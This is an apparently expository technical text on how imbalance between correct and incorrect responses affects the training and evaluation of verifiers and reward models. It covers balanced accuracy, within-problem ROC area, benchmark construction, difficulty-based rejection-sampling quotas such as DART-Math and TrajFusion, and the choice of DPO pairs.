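Discarding responses makes sense when the trainer has more than it can use. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, generate 1,024 responses per step, eight for each of 128 problems, but train the verifier on only 128 of them. They choose equal numbers of correct and incorrect responses and drop problems with no correct response. They need only 64 correct responses, or 6.25% of those generated, so balancing is easy unless the policy is very weak. They report no run without balancing. They note that responses are mostly incorrect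 early in training and mostly correct later, so the more common label can switch, and a weight fixed at the start would eventually favour the more common label.

Of these remedies, only sampling more adds examples of the rarer class, and it takes about 1/p samples to get each additional correct response. There is no reason to discard the surplus incorrect responses when training a scoring verifier, unless training on them takes too much compute.

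Reweighting keeps all the data and can adapt as the mix of correct and incorrect responses changes. *RL Tango* (2025) trains a generator and a verifier in turns. The generator's early responses are mostly incorrect, and under ordinary GRPO the verifier soon answered "incorrect" every time. To prevent this, *RL Tango* multiplies each advantage by a factor inversely proportional to the square root of the number of responses in its class, using running averages. On a set that is 75% incorrect, each correct response gets 1.73 times the weight of an incorrect one, which reduces the imbalance but still leaves the incorrect class with 63% of the total weight. Reweighting has to start before the verifier collapses, because when all its answers in a group are the same, the advantages are zero and multiplying them has no effect.

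Supervised training can also use reweighting. *Implicit Actor Critic Coupling via a Supervised Learning Framework for RLVR* (2025) gives correct and incorrect responses different weights when their numbers are uneven. With cross-entropy, such weights shift the log-odds as resampling does. The results in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) seem to conflict with this. Discarding examples from the more common class raised the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies from 0.052 to 0.186, while class weights raised it only to 0.058. Those models were ensembles of decision trees, so the result may not carry over to a language model trained with cross-entropy.

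A trainer can also change the loss or the reward. With a pairwise loss, the overall proportions of the labels no longer favour either one. On identical data, *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* found that a model trained with a pairwise loss accepted fewer incorrect steps than one trained to judge each step separately. Deng and colleagues go further by requiring an input that makes the program fail, which rewards finding a mistake. This method needs evidence that a machine can check, such as an input that exposes a faulty program. Written proofs and word problems usually offer no such test, so for them the trainer has to rely on the mix of examples, the weights or the loss.

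## How the mix of correct and incorrect responses changes measured accuracy

The mix of correct and incorrect responses matters for testing a verifier as well as for training one. Researchers test verifiers on sampled responses with known labels, and the same verifier can score very differently on two test sets that differ only in their share of correct responses.

A verdict can be right in two ways. The *true-positive rate* (TPR) is the share of correct responses that the verifier accepts, and the *true-negative rate* (TNR) is the share of incorrect responses that it rejects. If a share π of the responses is correct, then

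accuracy = π × TPR + (1 − π) × TNR.

Take a verifier that accepts 90% of correct responses and rejects 60% of incorrect ones:

| Share of correct responses | Accuracy | Accuracy of always saying "correct" | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 87% | 90% | 95% | 75% |
| 50% | 75% | 50% | 69% | 75% |
| 10% | 63% | 10% | 20% | 75% |

On the first set, the verifier scores three points lower than marking every response correct would. On the last set, marking every response incorrect would score 90%. The verifier is more accurate than both of these strategies only when between 31% and 86% of the responses are correct.

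*Precision* is the share of accepted responses that are correct. If 100 of 1,000 responses are correct, this verifier accepts 90 of the correct responses and 360 of the 900 incorrect ones, so its precision is 90/450, or 20%. A policy fine-tuned on the accepted responses would get four incorrect responses for every correct one, rather than the nine it would get from all 1,000.

### Measures that leave out the proportions

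*Balanced accuracy* is the average of the two rates, so it doesn't depend on the mix of correct and incorrect responses. Here it is (0.9 + 0.6)/2 = 0.75. A judge that gives every response the same verdict scores 0.5. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for choosing the automatic judges that measure how often language models misbehave. In one of the paper's examples, 8.3% of 1,000 responses break a rule. Judge A catches 76% of the violations and clears 85% of the other responses, while judge B catches 57% and clears 92%. B has higher accuracy (90% against 85%) but lower balanced accuracy (0.75 against 0.81). A judge that never reported a violation would have an accuracy of 91.7%, higher than either.

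Their argument is based on using the judge to compare models. If two models truly differ by ten points in how often they break the rule, the difference measured with the judge is ten points times TPR + TNR − 1, a quantity called *Youden's J*. Since J is twice the balanced accuracy minus one, the measured difference is larger with a judge that has higher balanced accuracy.

This leaves out sampling noise. An estimate from n responses has a standard deviation of √(y(1 − y)/n), where y is the share that the judge flags, so a judge that flags few responses gives steadier estimates. Dividing J by √(y(1 − y)) makes judges A and B almost equal. In a second example from Collot and colleagues, the judge with the lower balanced accuracy scores about 16% higher on this measure. Balanced accuracy is good for avoiding rewarding judges that always give the same answer, but the judge with the highest balanced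 accuracy isn't always the one that best separates two models.

Reward models output scores, so their two rates depend on the acceptance threshold the user sets. The *ROC curve* plots the share of correct responses accepted against the share of incorrect ones accepted, at every threshold. The area under the curve is the probability that a randomly chosen correct response scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, which is the definition *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses. Ties count as half, and random scores give an area of 0.5. A verifier that gives only two verdicts has an area equal to its balanced accuracy. The verifier in the example above ranks a pair correctly with probability 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 and ties with probability 0.42, so its area is 0.54 + 0.21 = 0.75.

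Both measures stay constant only if the mix changes by adding or removing correct or incorrect responses at random. Real changes in the mix usually come from different problems or a different generator, which also change the two rates. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025) used 15 language models as both generators and verifiers. Verifiers accepted more of the correct responses as problems got easier, and rejected fewer of the incorrect ones as generators got stronger, because strong generators make subtler mistakes. Suppose the set with 90% correct responses came from a stronger generator, which lowered the verifier's TNR to 40%. The verifier's balanced accuracy would drop from 0.75 to 0.65, but its accuracy would be 85%, still higher than on the evenly mixed set.

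### Recognising easy problems

ROC area has another weakness when a test set covers many problems. Most pairs of a correct and an incorrect response then come from different problems, so the shortcut of recognising easy problems helps a model as much in testing as in training.

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, give an example with two problems and ten responses to each. Nine responses to the first problem are correct, and all ten get a score of 1. One response to the second is correct, and all ten get a score of 0. This gives 100 pairs of one correct and one incorrect response. In 81 of them, a correct response to the first problem scores higher than an incorrect response to the second. In another 18, both responses are to the same problem, so their scores tie. In the remaining pair, the incorrect response scores higher. Counting each tie as half, the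 pooled area under the ROC curve is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.9, even though the scores are useless for choosing among responses to either problem.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the general relation as

pooled area = λ × area within problems + (1 − λ) × area between problems,

where λ is the share of correct–incorrect pairs that come from the same problem. With equal numbers of responses to each problem, λ can't exceed one divided by the number of problems. On a test set of 500 problems, a reward model that went from random to perfect ranking within every problem would raise this term by at most 0.001.

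The gap between pooled and within-problem area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is large in practice. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues scored responses by the generating model's certainty about its tokens, using five models and three benchmarks. Their best measure had an average AUROC of 0.80 when pooled but only 0.58 within problems. About 99% of the pooled pairs compared responses to different problems. Bulut rebuilt a published probe that uses a model's internal state after only four tokens to predict whether the final answer will be correct. Its AUROC was 0.849 when pooled but 0.496 within problems, no better than chance. On another collection of 192,000 responses, a measure of problem difficulty that ignored the responses reached a pooled AUROC of 0.873. None of these scores come from a trained reward model, but the same arithmetic applies to any score.

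Comparing responses only within a problem removes the effect, because a score that depends on the problem alone ties on every pair and gets exactly 0.5. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) uses the term *within-question discrimination* for the share of pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect response to the same problem, in which the correct response scores higher. This is the relevant measure for best-of-n, which compares only responses to the same problem. A system that decides which answers to show users compares responses across problems, so recognising hard problems is a useful skill there.

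An average over problems can still hide failures. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) measured one reward model's ROC area within each mixed group and found a median of 0.92 but a mean of 0.79. The model ranked responses very well in most groups but badly in a minority, where using its scores as rewards could do harm.

A within-problem measure does not cover problems whose responses are all correct or all incorrect. In the experiments by Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, only 865 of 1,290 model-question pairs had both correct and incorrect responses.

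### How benchmarks set the mix

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced a reward-model benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. For its correctness tests, they took up to 500 prompts from each of five existing benchmarks and sampled 32 responses per prompt from each of four language models. They discarded prompts whose responses were all correct or all incorrect, and most of those with fewer than 10% or more than 90% correct. This left 2,555 prompts with 81,760 responses.

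They drew five pairs of responses from each remaining prompt, each pair containing one correct and one incorrect response. A reward model scores a point when it prefers the correct one, so random choice gets 50% and recognising easy prompts doesn't raise accuracy. Equal numbers still don't remove every shortcut. A baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel scored only 31% on the programming prompts. If it favours the longer response, as its name implies, favouring the shorter one would score about 69%, more than all but one of the reward models and language-model judges in the comparison.

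Frick and colleagues also report ROC areas. They first rescale the scores for each prompt so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, which stops a reward model from gaining by giving higher scores to all responses to easy prompts. But the pooled area still compares responses to different prompts, so it can fall below 1 even when the reward model ranks the responses to each prompt perfectly. Suppose it does so for two prompts with four responses each, and the rescaled scores for each prompt are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. If one response to the first prompt and three to the second are correct, the pooled area is 0.875, partly because an incorrect response to the first prompt gets 2/3 while a correct response to the second gets 1/3.

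*VerifyBench* tests judges that see the reference answer, unlike the reward models discussed so far. To build it, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had people check the labels, then kept 1,000 questions with exactly one correct and one incorrect response each. Judges evaluate each response separately, so a judge that always gives the same verdict scores 50%.

A second set, VerifyBench-Hard, has 291 correct and 709 incorrect responses, so a judge that labels every response incorrect scores 70.9%. Of the 21 general-purpose language models that Yan and colleagues tested as judges, 12 scored less than that. The verifier that accepts 90% of correct responses and rejects 60% of incorrect ones would score 68.7% on this set and 75% on the balanced set.

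The mix explains little of the fall in scores between the two sets. GPT-4o dropped from 93.2% to 72.6%. Its score on the balanced set means that the share of correct responses it accepts and the share of incorrect responses it rejects add up to 186.3%. The new mix would lower its accuracy most if GPT-4o accepted every correct response and rejected 86.3% of incorrect ones, but its accuracy would still be 90.3%. At least 17 of the 20 points lost therefore come from harder responses.

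The skew doesn't represent any generator's pass rate either. Yan and colleagues picked responses on which five strong judges had split three to two, and they attribute the surplus of incorrect responses to large models' tendency to accept wrong answers. Since only two or three of the five judges were right about each response, their average accuracy can't exceed 60% unless they change their verdicts in the final test. Their reported scores average 60.6%. The selection therefore biases comparisons against these five judges and in favor of judges that weren't used in it.

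*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the reward model four responses to each prompt, usually one correct and three incorrect, and counts a success when the correct one scores highest. Random choice gets 25%, compared with 50% on a test with pairs, which leaves more room between chance and weak reward models. The format also lowers scores. If a reward model ranks the correct response above any one incorrect response 80% of the time, it will rank the correct response above all three 80% of the time if its mistakes fall on the same prompts, 51% if they are independent, and 40% if no prompt has more than one mistake. Leading models scored at least 20 points lower than on the original RewardBench, which used pairs, and part of that drop comes from the format.

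Builders of a heavily skewed dataset can also keep the mix and change the metric. In *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) worked with answers to questions from a search engine. Because 86.86% of the answers were correct, they report the *F1 score* for incorrect sentences. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and recall here is the share of incorrect sentences that the model finds, so a model that never reports a mistake scores 0. Their reward models scored between 0.26 and 0.34, a difficulty that plain accuracy would have hidden because most answers were correct.

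But F1 still depends on the mix. On incorrect responses, the verifier with rates of 90% and 60% gets an F1 of 0.48 when 10% of the responses are incorrect and 0.71 when half are. An F1 of 0.34 on this dataset therefore can't be compared directly with an F1 from a dataset with a larger share of mistakes. Ma and colleagues also test whether the reward model can find the worst of several answers to the same question. Their best model did so 37% of the time.

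### What dropping extreme prompts removes

Frick and colleagues had good reasons to drop prompts. If all 32 responses have the same label, no reward model can choose a better one. If very few are correct, some of those may be lucky guesses with invalid reasoning. The filter is less effective against guessing on GPQA, a set of four-option science questions, because a policy that guesses at random is right 25% of the time and its prompts pass the 10% minimum. The best score was 63% on GPQA, compared with 86% on MATH.

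Apart from the exceptions, the filter keeps only prompts with between four and 28 correct responses out of 32. At a true pass rate of 0.05, 93% of prompts have fewer than four, and at 0.1, 60% do. The results therefore show how well a reward model chooses when the generator already succeeds fairly often, but they provide little evidence about how well it finds one correct response among 100. Selection could help most in that case, and the reward model that Brown and colleagues tested did poorly at it.

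The gain measured on such a benchmark also overstates the likely gain on a full set of problems. Suppose 300 of 1,000 problems pass the filter, and a reward model raises the share solved on these from 50% to 80%. That adds 90 solved problems, which is a gain of 30 percentage points on the filtered problems but only nine on the full set. The remaining 700 problems might add a little more, but we can't estimate how much from the benchmark.

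Pairwise accuracy also doesn't measure how often a verifier accepts incorrect responses to problems with no correct response. A useful verifier should reject every response to such a problem, but a test that pairs correct responses with incorrect ones leaves these problems out. Two reward models could have the same pairwise accuracy even if one gives high scores to every response to an unsolved problem and the other gives them all low scores.

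Because the filter depends on the generator, each of the four language models has its own set of prompts. A stronger generator's set has fewer easy prompts and more hard ones. Differences in a reward model's score across generators therefore reflect both the difficulty of the prompts and the subtlety of the mistakes. Zhou, Xu and colleagues kept a wider range of difficulty. They tested eight responses per problem, four correct and four incorrect where possible, and used more of the common kind on very easy or very hard problems. They reported the two rates separately by difficulty.

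### Pairs with the same label

Pairs of one correct and one incorrect response leave out something else, namely whether a reward model gives equally good responses equal scores. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, split accuracy over all pairs into two parts:

accuracy = P(different quality) × discriminative ability + P(equal quality) × specificity.

*Discriminative ability* is the probability that the better of two responses scores higher. *Specificity* is the probability that two equally good responses get the same score. In practice, scores within a small tolerance count as the same.

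If responses are graded only as correct or incorrect, two responses to a problem with pass rate p differ in quality with probability 2p(1 − p). A reward model that always scores correct responses above incorrect ones but never gives two responses the same score gets only these pairs right, so its accuracy is 50% at a pass rate of 0.5 and 18% at 0.1. The same model would score 100% on tests that use only correct–incorrect pairs.

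In one of their examples, the task is to name a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. Six of the eight candidate answers are correct because the doubles champions count too. A popular reward model from the Skywork series had a discriminative ability of 83% but a specificity of 25%, with a tolerance of 3 on its own scale. It scored the men's singles champion at −1.3 and one of the men's doubles champions at −19.3, which was lower than its score for a player who had not won.

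In reinforcement learning with GRPO, when all the responses in a group are correct, a checker gives them equal rewards and the group produces no update. A reward model gives them slightly different scores, and because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, it enlarges even very small differences. The policy then learns whatever feature raises the reward model's score, such as a style of writing.

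Viswanathan and colleagues reduce this by sorting scores into groups and giving every response in a group the same reward. They set the boundaries by running the reward model several times with parts of the network randomly switched off, which shows how uncertain each score is. Across two mathematics benchmarks and one for following instructions, policies trained on grouped scores were never significantly worse than those trained on raw scores, and often much better. The method assumes that many responses are equally good, but two correct proofs can differ in clarity, and a trainer who cares about clarity would want their scores to differ.

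### Accuracy and usefulness for training

A verifier's verdicts can also serve directly as rewards for a policy. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) analyses GRPO with a verifier that makes mistakes at fixed rates. In a large group, the average advantage of correct responses exceeds that of incorrect ones by J/σ, where J is the rate at which the verifier accepts correct responses minus the rate at which it accepts incorrect ones, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The policy therefore improves if J is positive, does not change if J is zero and gets worse if J is negative. In experiments on Python problems with artificial errors in the rewards, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model improved when J was positive and got worse when J was negative.

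Balanced accuracy above 0.5 thus settles the direction of learning in this model, but the speed depends on the mix as well. Compared with a perfect checker, the average update shrinks to

J × √(π(1 − π)) / √(a(1 − a)),

where π is the policy's share of correct responses and a is the share that the verifier accepts. This is the correlation between the verdicts and the true labels. For the verifier with rates of 90% and 60%, it is 0.52 when half the responses are correct and 0.30 when a tenth are, although J is 0.5 in both cases.

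Real errors are less evenly spread than this theory assumes. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained policies with software tests that let some faulty programs through. As predicted for a positive J, faulty programs did not become more common in any of the three families it studied, but in two of them their share stayed flat instead of shrinking. Close to half of the reward given in error went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks that a simple analysis could have identified in advance but that an average J does not reveal.

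Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that a reward model that scores responses can rank every pair correctly and still train a policy arbitrarily slowly if the responses the policy is likely to write get nearly equal scores. As the reward variance shrinks, the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3.

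One experiment used a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and treated an existing reward model as the true measure of quality. An artificial reward model kept the true ranking but moved the scores closer together, so it had 100% accuracy and a variance of 0.11. It improved the policy more slowly than trained reward models with accuracies of about 59% to 66% on the policy's own responses and variances between 0.31 and 0.63. For the first couple of epochs, one of the trained models even improved the policy more than the true measure did. With longer training, the trained models did less well by comparison because the policy began to exploit their mistakes.

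After one epoch, the true improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The negative correlation is largely due to including the squeezed model, and Razin and colleagues note that the relationship can differ for other sets of reward models. An average of accuracy and variance predicted improvement best, with a correlation of 0.94. The theory covers plain policy gradients, but GRPO rescales the scores in each group, which undoes any uniform squeezing. Best-of-n uses only the ranking, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it.

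Benchmark accuracy can still help predict how well a reward model will work in training. Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to choose training pairs for DPO, trained a Llama model on each set, and collected 12,190 votes from people comparing the trained models' responses. Among the correctness measures, ROC area and pairwise accuracy correlated best with the votes. They report a correlation of 0.77 between their evaluations and the votes, but with only nine reward models, a 95% confidence interval is about 0.2 to 0.95. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the votes.

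Malik and colleagues found that scores on RewardBench 2 predicted best-of-n results well and gave some guidance for reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, however, the policy could do much worse if the reward model was built on a different family of language models from the policy, even if the reward model had a high benchmark score. Razin and colleagues' theory offers an explanation, because the same reward model can give widely spread scores to one policy's responses and nearly equal scores to another's.

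## DART-Math: a quota of correct responses for each problem

A trainer can also improve a policy without a reward model by fine-tuning it on its correct responses (rejection sampling fine-tuning). If the policy attempts every problem n times, a problem with pass rate p supplies about n × p examples, so easy problems supply most of the training data.

If one problem has a pass rate of 0.9 and another has a pass rate of 0.05, sampling 40 responses to each yields on average 36 correct responses to the easy problem and two to the hard one. The hard problem also has a 13% chance of yielding none. Sampling more responses to each problem lowers that chance, but the average ratio stays at 18 to one.

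*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to generate 192 responses to each of 100 counting problems. The 34 hardest problems, which the model had solved at most once in eight earlier attempts, supplied only 595 (7.5%) of the 7,961 distinct correct responses.

In *DART-Math*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found the same bias in MetaMathQA, a popular training set generated with GPT-3.5. They examined the part that adds new responses to the MATH training problems, which come in five levels of difficulty. The table gives the share of problems at each level with at least one correct response.

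| Training set | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMathQA | 98.1% | 93.6% | 86.7% | 76.6% | 48.9% |
| Ordinary rejection sampling with a stronger generator | 99.6% | 98.2% | 95.2% | 89.8% | 62.9% |
| DART-Math | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.1% |

MetaMathQA kept 82.8% of problems across all levels but lost 51.1% of those at Level 5, the hardest. Although Level 5 is the largest of the five levels, it supplied only 10.5% of the responses.

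### Uniform and Prop2Diff

Tong and colleagues fixed the number of correct responses instead of the number of attempts. Their first method, Uniform, samples responses to a problem until 40 are correct. Their second, Prop2Diff, deliberately favours hard problems:

1. Estimate each problem's difficulty as the share of its responses that are incorrect.
2. Set a quota of correct responses in proportion to the difficulty, up to 192 for the hardest problems.
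3. Sample until the quota is full, and keep at least one correct response to every problem, however easy.

Both methods stop at a cap on the number of attempts and keep whatever correct responses they have by then. For the two example problems, without a cap, the averages are:

| Method | Examples from the easy problem (p = 0.9) | Examples from the hard problem (p = 0.05) | Attempts at the easy problem | Attempts at the hard problem |
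|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, n = 40 | 36 | 2 | 40 | 40 |
| Uniform | 40 | 40 | 44 | 800 |
| Prop2Diff | 19 | 182 | 21 | 3,648 |

DART-Math used DeepSeekMath-7B-RL, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, to generate responses to the roughly 15,000 training problems in GSM8K and MATH. Each method produced a dataset of about 590,000 examples. The Prop2Diff dataset has an average of 8.5 responses per GSM8K problem and 107 per Level 5 MATH problem.

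With a cap of 2,048 attempts per problem, Uniform filled its quota for more than 90% of the problems and used about 5 million responses in total. Prop2Diff needed a cap of about 8,000 and more than 15 million responses to fill its quotas for the same share of problems. A problem typically reaches its quota before the cap if its pass rate is above the quota divided by the cap, which is 40/2,048 for Uniform and 192/8,000 for the hardest problems under Prop2Diff. Both fractions are about 2%, so roughly one problem in ten probably had a pass rate below 2%.

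For the final datasets, Tong and colleagues aimed for 192 correct responses to every problem and filled more than 95% of these quotas. This took about 150 million responses, or 160 days of computing on one A100 GPU. The quotas allowed at most about 2.9 million responses in total, so some 98% of those generated went unused. The researchers suggest that filling 85% or 90% of the quotas might have worked nearly as well with much less computing, but they didn't test this.

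They then fine-tuned four models on each dataset and on an equally large one from ordinary rejection sampling. The scores are average accuracies on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | Ordinary | Uniform | Prop2Diff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 34.3% | 37.4% | 38.8% |
| Llama3-8B | 35.2% | 38.7% | 39.7% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 48.3% | 49.2% | 49.4% |
| Llama3-70B | 48.5% | 49.1% | 49.3% |

The two weaker models gained the most, including almost seven points on MATH with Prop2Diff. Tong and colleagues suggest that the stronger models had already learned most of what they could from these problems. On GSM8K, Prop2Diff scored 0.6 to 1.4 points below ordinary rejection sampling with all four models, which is consistent with its having fewer easy examples.

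These comparisons hold the size of the training set constant, but not the number of responses sampled. Ordinary rejection sampling with the same number of attempts would have produced a much larger dataset. But more data alone might not have closed the gap, because both quota methods stayed ahead on Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B when Tong and colleagues varied the number of MATH examples up to nearly a million.

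Hard problems also seem to need more than one example each. Adding one correct response for each problem missing from the ordinary dataset barely improved accuracy on MATH. But guaranteeing every problem at least one response made a large difference for easy problems, raising accuracy on GSM8K by about eight points when the Prop2Diff dataset was small.

A quota for hard problems also collects more responses that reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning. If flawed reasoning reaches the correct answer 1% of the time, as in the earlier calculation for GSM8K, about 16% of the "correct" responses are flawed on a problem that the policy solves soundly 5% of the time. Ordinary sampling with 40 attempts would collect fewer than one flawed response from this problem on average, while Prop2Diff would collect about 29.

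*Beyond Rejection Sampling* (Deng, Tong and colleagues, 2026) later used ordinary rejection sampling with a newer generator and a wider range of problems. With 100,000 examples, DeepSeekMath-7B averaged 50.2% on the same six benchmarks, slightly more than it had with 590,000 examples from Prop2Diff.

### Two, ten, then a hundred attempts

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning*, use a cheaper rule that needs no estimate of difficulty. The policy attempts every problem twice. Problems with no correct response get ten more attempts, and those still unsolved get another hundred. The expected results for one problem follow from its pass rate:

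| Pass rate | Average attempts | Average correct responses | Chance of no correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 1.9 | practically 0 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 2.3 | practically 0 |
| 0.05 | 65 | 3.3 | 0.3% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.0 | 32% |

Most problems therefore supply between one and three examples on average, and none takes more than 112 attempts. The number of examples still depends heavily on chance. A problem with a pass rate of 0.05 supplies about five if it reaches the last stage, but usually only one if the policy solves it earlier.

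The measured benefit was small. Liu, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on staged responses alone, and its accuracy rose from 74.2% to 74.4% on MATH500 but fell from 91.7% to 90.6% on GSM8K. Adding the staged responses to a set of self-correction examples raised MATH500 accuracy from 75.4% to 76.0%, or three more problems solved. The researchers report no run of ordinary rejection sampling with the same number of attempts, so there is no evidence yet that the schedule itself helps.

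A trainer can make the samples more varied instead of drawing more of them. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) describes a method that injects random embeddings, the vectors a model uses to represent its input, while the model generates responses. With the same number of responses, the share of hard problems with at least one correct response rose from 23.75% to 49.68%. But fine-tuning on these responses scored only 1.66 points higher than fine-tuning on ordinary samples.

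### What the incorrect responses could have taught

Quotas correct the mix of problems, but they still discard every incorrect response. Discarding them seemed to do little harm when Xiong and colleagues compared imitation with GRPO, since the improved imitation method came within a point of GRPO on both models. However, their imitation method drew new responses from the current policy at every iteration, while ordinary rejection sampling fine-tuning often samples only once, before training starts.

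Chaudhry tested sampling once, and the gap between imitation and GRPO was much larger. Imitation and GRPO each used 19,200 responses to the same 100 problems. The original model solved 67.3% of the test problems, the imitation model 69.6% and the GRPO model 78.8%. Chaudhry tried nine settings for imitation and only one for GRPO, so poor tuning of imitation probably doesn't explain the gap.

Most of GRPO's gain came from hard problems. On the 100 hardest test problems, the original model scored 29.0%. Across three choices of training problems, imitation scored between 23% and 30%, and GRPO scored between 41% and 58%. Ordinary rejection sampling supplied few examples for such problems, so part of the gap may come from its bias toward easy problems rather than from discarding incorrect responses. Chaudhry did not include an imitation run with a quota for each problem, which would have helped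 to separate these two causes.

Chaudhry tested the effect of fresh samples on 73 problems that the original model solved sometimes but not always. Imitation scored 66.9% after one round of sampling and 70.1% after three, compared with 77.8% for GRPO. Resampling closed about 30% of the gap with GRPO. GRPO sampled from an updated policy 300 times, so more rounds of resampling might have closed more of it. These results come from one model and one artificial task.

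Incorrect responses can also do harm. Xiong and colleagues tested which ones do by removing different groups from training with Reinforce, the older algorithm that does not subtract the group mean. On a small Llama model, removing problems with no correct response raised the training reward the most, while removing problems with only correct responses did little. On the larger Qwen model, removing both kinds gave an average of 56.4%, about the same as GRPO and 2.5 points more than plain Reinforce. DAPO, covered in the next section, adds such a filter to GRPO.

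Xiong and colleagues blame misleading updates from groups with no correct response, but one of their results fits this explanation poorly. Subtracting each group's mean reward also cancels the updates from these groups, yet this change alone did not improve the training reward.

When a problem has both correct and incorrect responses, the incorrect ones seem to help partly by keeping the policy's responses varied. If so, other ways of keeping responses varied may provide some of the same benefit. Xiong and colleagues loosened the limit on how much a single update can raise a token's probability. With this change, imitating only correct responses kept the policy's responses more varied and worked better late in training.

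### Putting mistakes into the training text

Deng, Tong and colleagues keep some incorrect responses and still train by imitation. In their method, TrajFusion, they combine several attempts at a problem into one training example: one or more incorrect attempts, each followed by a short remark that something is wrong, and then a correct attempt. The policy learns to write the whole text, including the mistakes.

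The method starts from 16 responses per problem. It counts the incorrect ones and the different wrong answers among them, then sets the number of incorrect attempts to include at

k = min(k_max, ⌊α × r × u⌋),

where r is the share of responses that are incorrect, u is the number of different wrong answers, α is a constant, k_max is an upper limit and the brackets mean rounding down. The most frequent wrong answers come first, each represented by its shortest response.

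In the cookie problem, five of eight responses were incorrect and all five gave different answers, so r × u is 0.625 × 5 ≈ 3.1. If α is 1, the example includes three incorrect attempts. If all five had given the same wrong answer, r × u would be 0.625 and the example would include none. With α at 1, the rule therefore leaves out a mistake that the generator makes every time it gets a problem wrong, although a policy might benefit from seeing that mistake corrected.

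Deng, Tong and colleagues compared TrajFusion with ordinary rejection sampling on the same problems and the same correct responses. TrajFusion raised average accuracy by two to six points, depending on the model and the amount of data. The fused examples are longer, so the policy trained on more text, and it also learned to check an attempt and try again.

A second experiment gives better evidence that the content of the mistakes matters. Choosing attempts with different wrong answers gave 43.2% on MATH, compared with 40.7% for repeating the most common wrong answer, with the same average number of incorrect attempts per example. Raising k_max from one to four also helped, but raising it to six gave no further improvement.

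TrajFusion can't use problems with no correct response, because each example has to end with a correct response. With 16 attempts, it drops a problem with a pass rate of 0.05 about 44% of the time. A trainer could combine it with a quota or staged sampling to keep more of these problems.

In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models only on responses marked incorrect. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 53.5% on mathematics whether it trained on correct or incorrect mathematics responses. On general reasoning tests, it averaged 66.2% after training on incorrect responses and 51.4% after training on correct ones. Tian and colleagues attribute this to the greater variety of the incorrect responses, many of which contain sound steps.

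But many of those responses may not have been wrong. When a language model classified the errors in the 3,660 mathematics responses marked incorrect, it put 2,599 of them in a category called "Evaluation System", which suggests a fault in the marking. Responses marked incorrect also tend to come from harder problems, so the experiment may partly show the benefit of training on those problems.

### Choosing one pair from hundreds of responses

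Preference training, such as DPO, uses low-quality responses as the rejected half of each pair. When a reward model scores the responses, trainers commonly choose the highest-scoring response and reject the lowest-scoring one. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that this rule can work less well as the number of responses grows.

Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained with DPO using five responses per prompt, scored 45.2% on AlpacaEval 2. It scored 46.9% with 20 responses per prompt, 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions, and the score is the share of responses that an automatic judge prefers to those of a reference model, adjusted for length.

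To find the cause, Xiao and colleagues sampled 200 responses per prompt and calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their reward scores. They then picked seven responses, namely the lowest-scoring, the highest-scoring and those closest to μ − 2σ, μ − σ, μ, μ + σ and μ + 2σ. These make 21 possible pairs, and they trained a separate model on each. With the highest-scoring response as the chosen one, the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct were:

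| Rejected response | AlpacaEval 2 score |
|---|---|
| Lowest | 43.1% |
| μ − 2σ | 48.1% |
| μ − σ | 47.8% |
| μ | 47.7% |
| μ + σ | 38.1% |
| μ + 2σ | 25.9% |

This model performs about equally well when the rejected response's score is anywhere from μ − 2σ to μ. It does worse when the rejected response scores nearly as high as the chosen one, because the policy has little difference to learn from. It also does worse when the rejected response is the lowest-scoring one, perhaps because the difference is too easy to learn. Training on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses gave the lowest training loss but not the best model, which Xiao and colleagues interpret as overfitting to outliers.

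Sampling more responses widens the gap between the highest and lowest scores. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the highest and lowest of five responses are 2.3 standard deviations apart on average, and the highest and lowest of 400 are 5.9 apart. Xiao and colleagues argue that a large gap makes the DPO loss almost flat, leaving little to learn. But their derivation puts the reward model's scores into the loss, while DPO computes its loss from the policy's own probabilities, so the measured training losses are better evidence for overfitting than the derivation.

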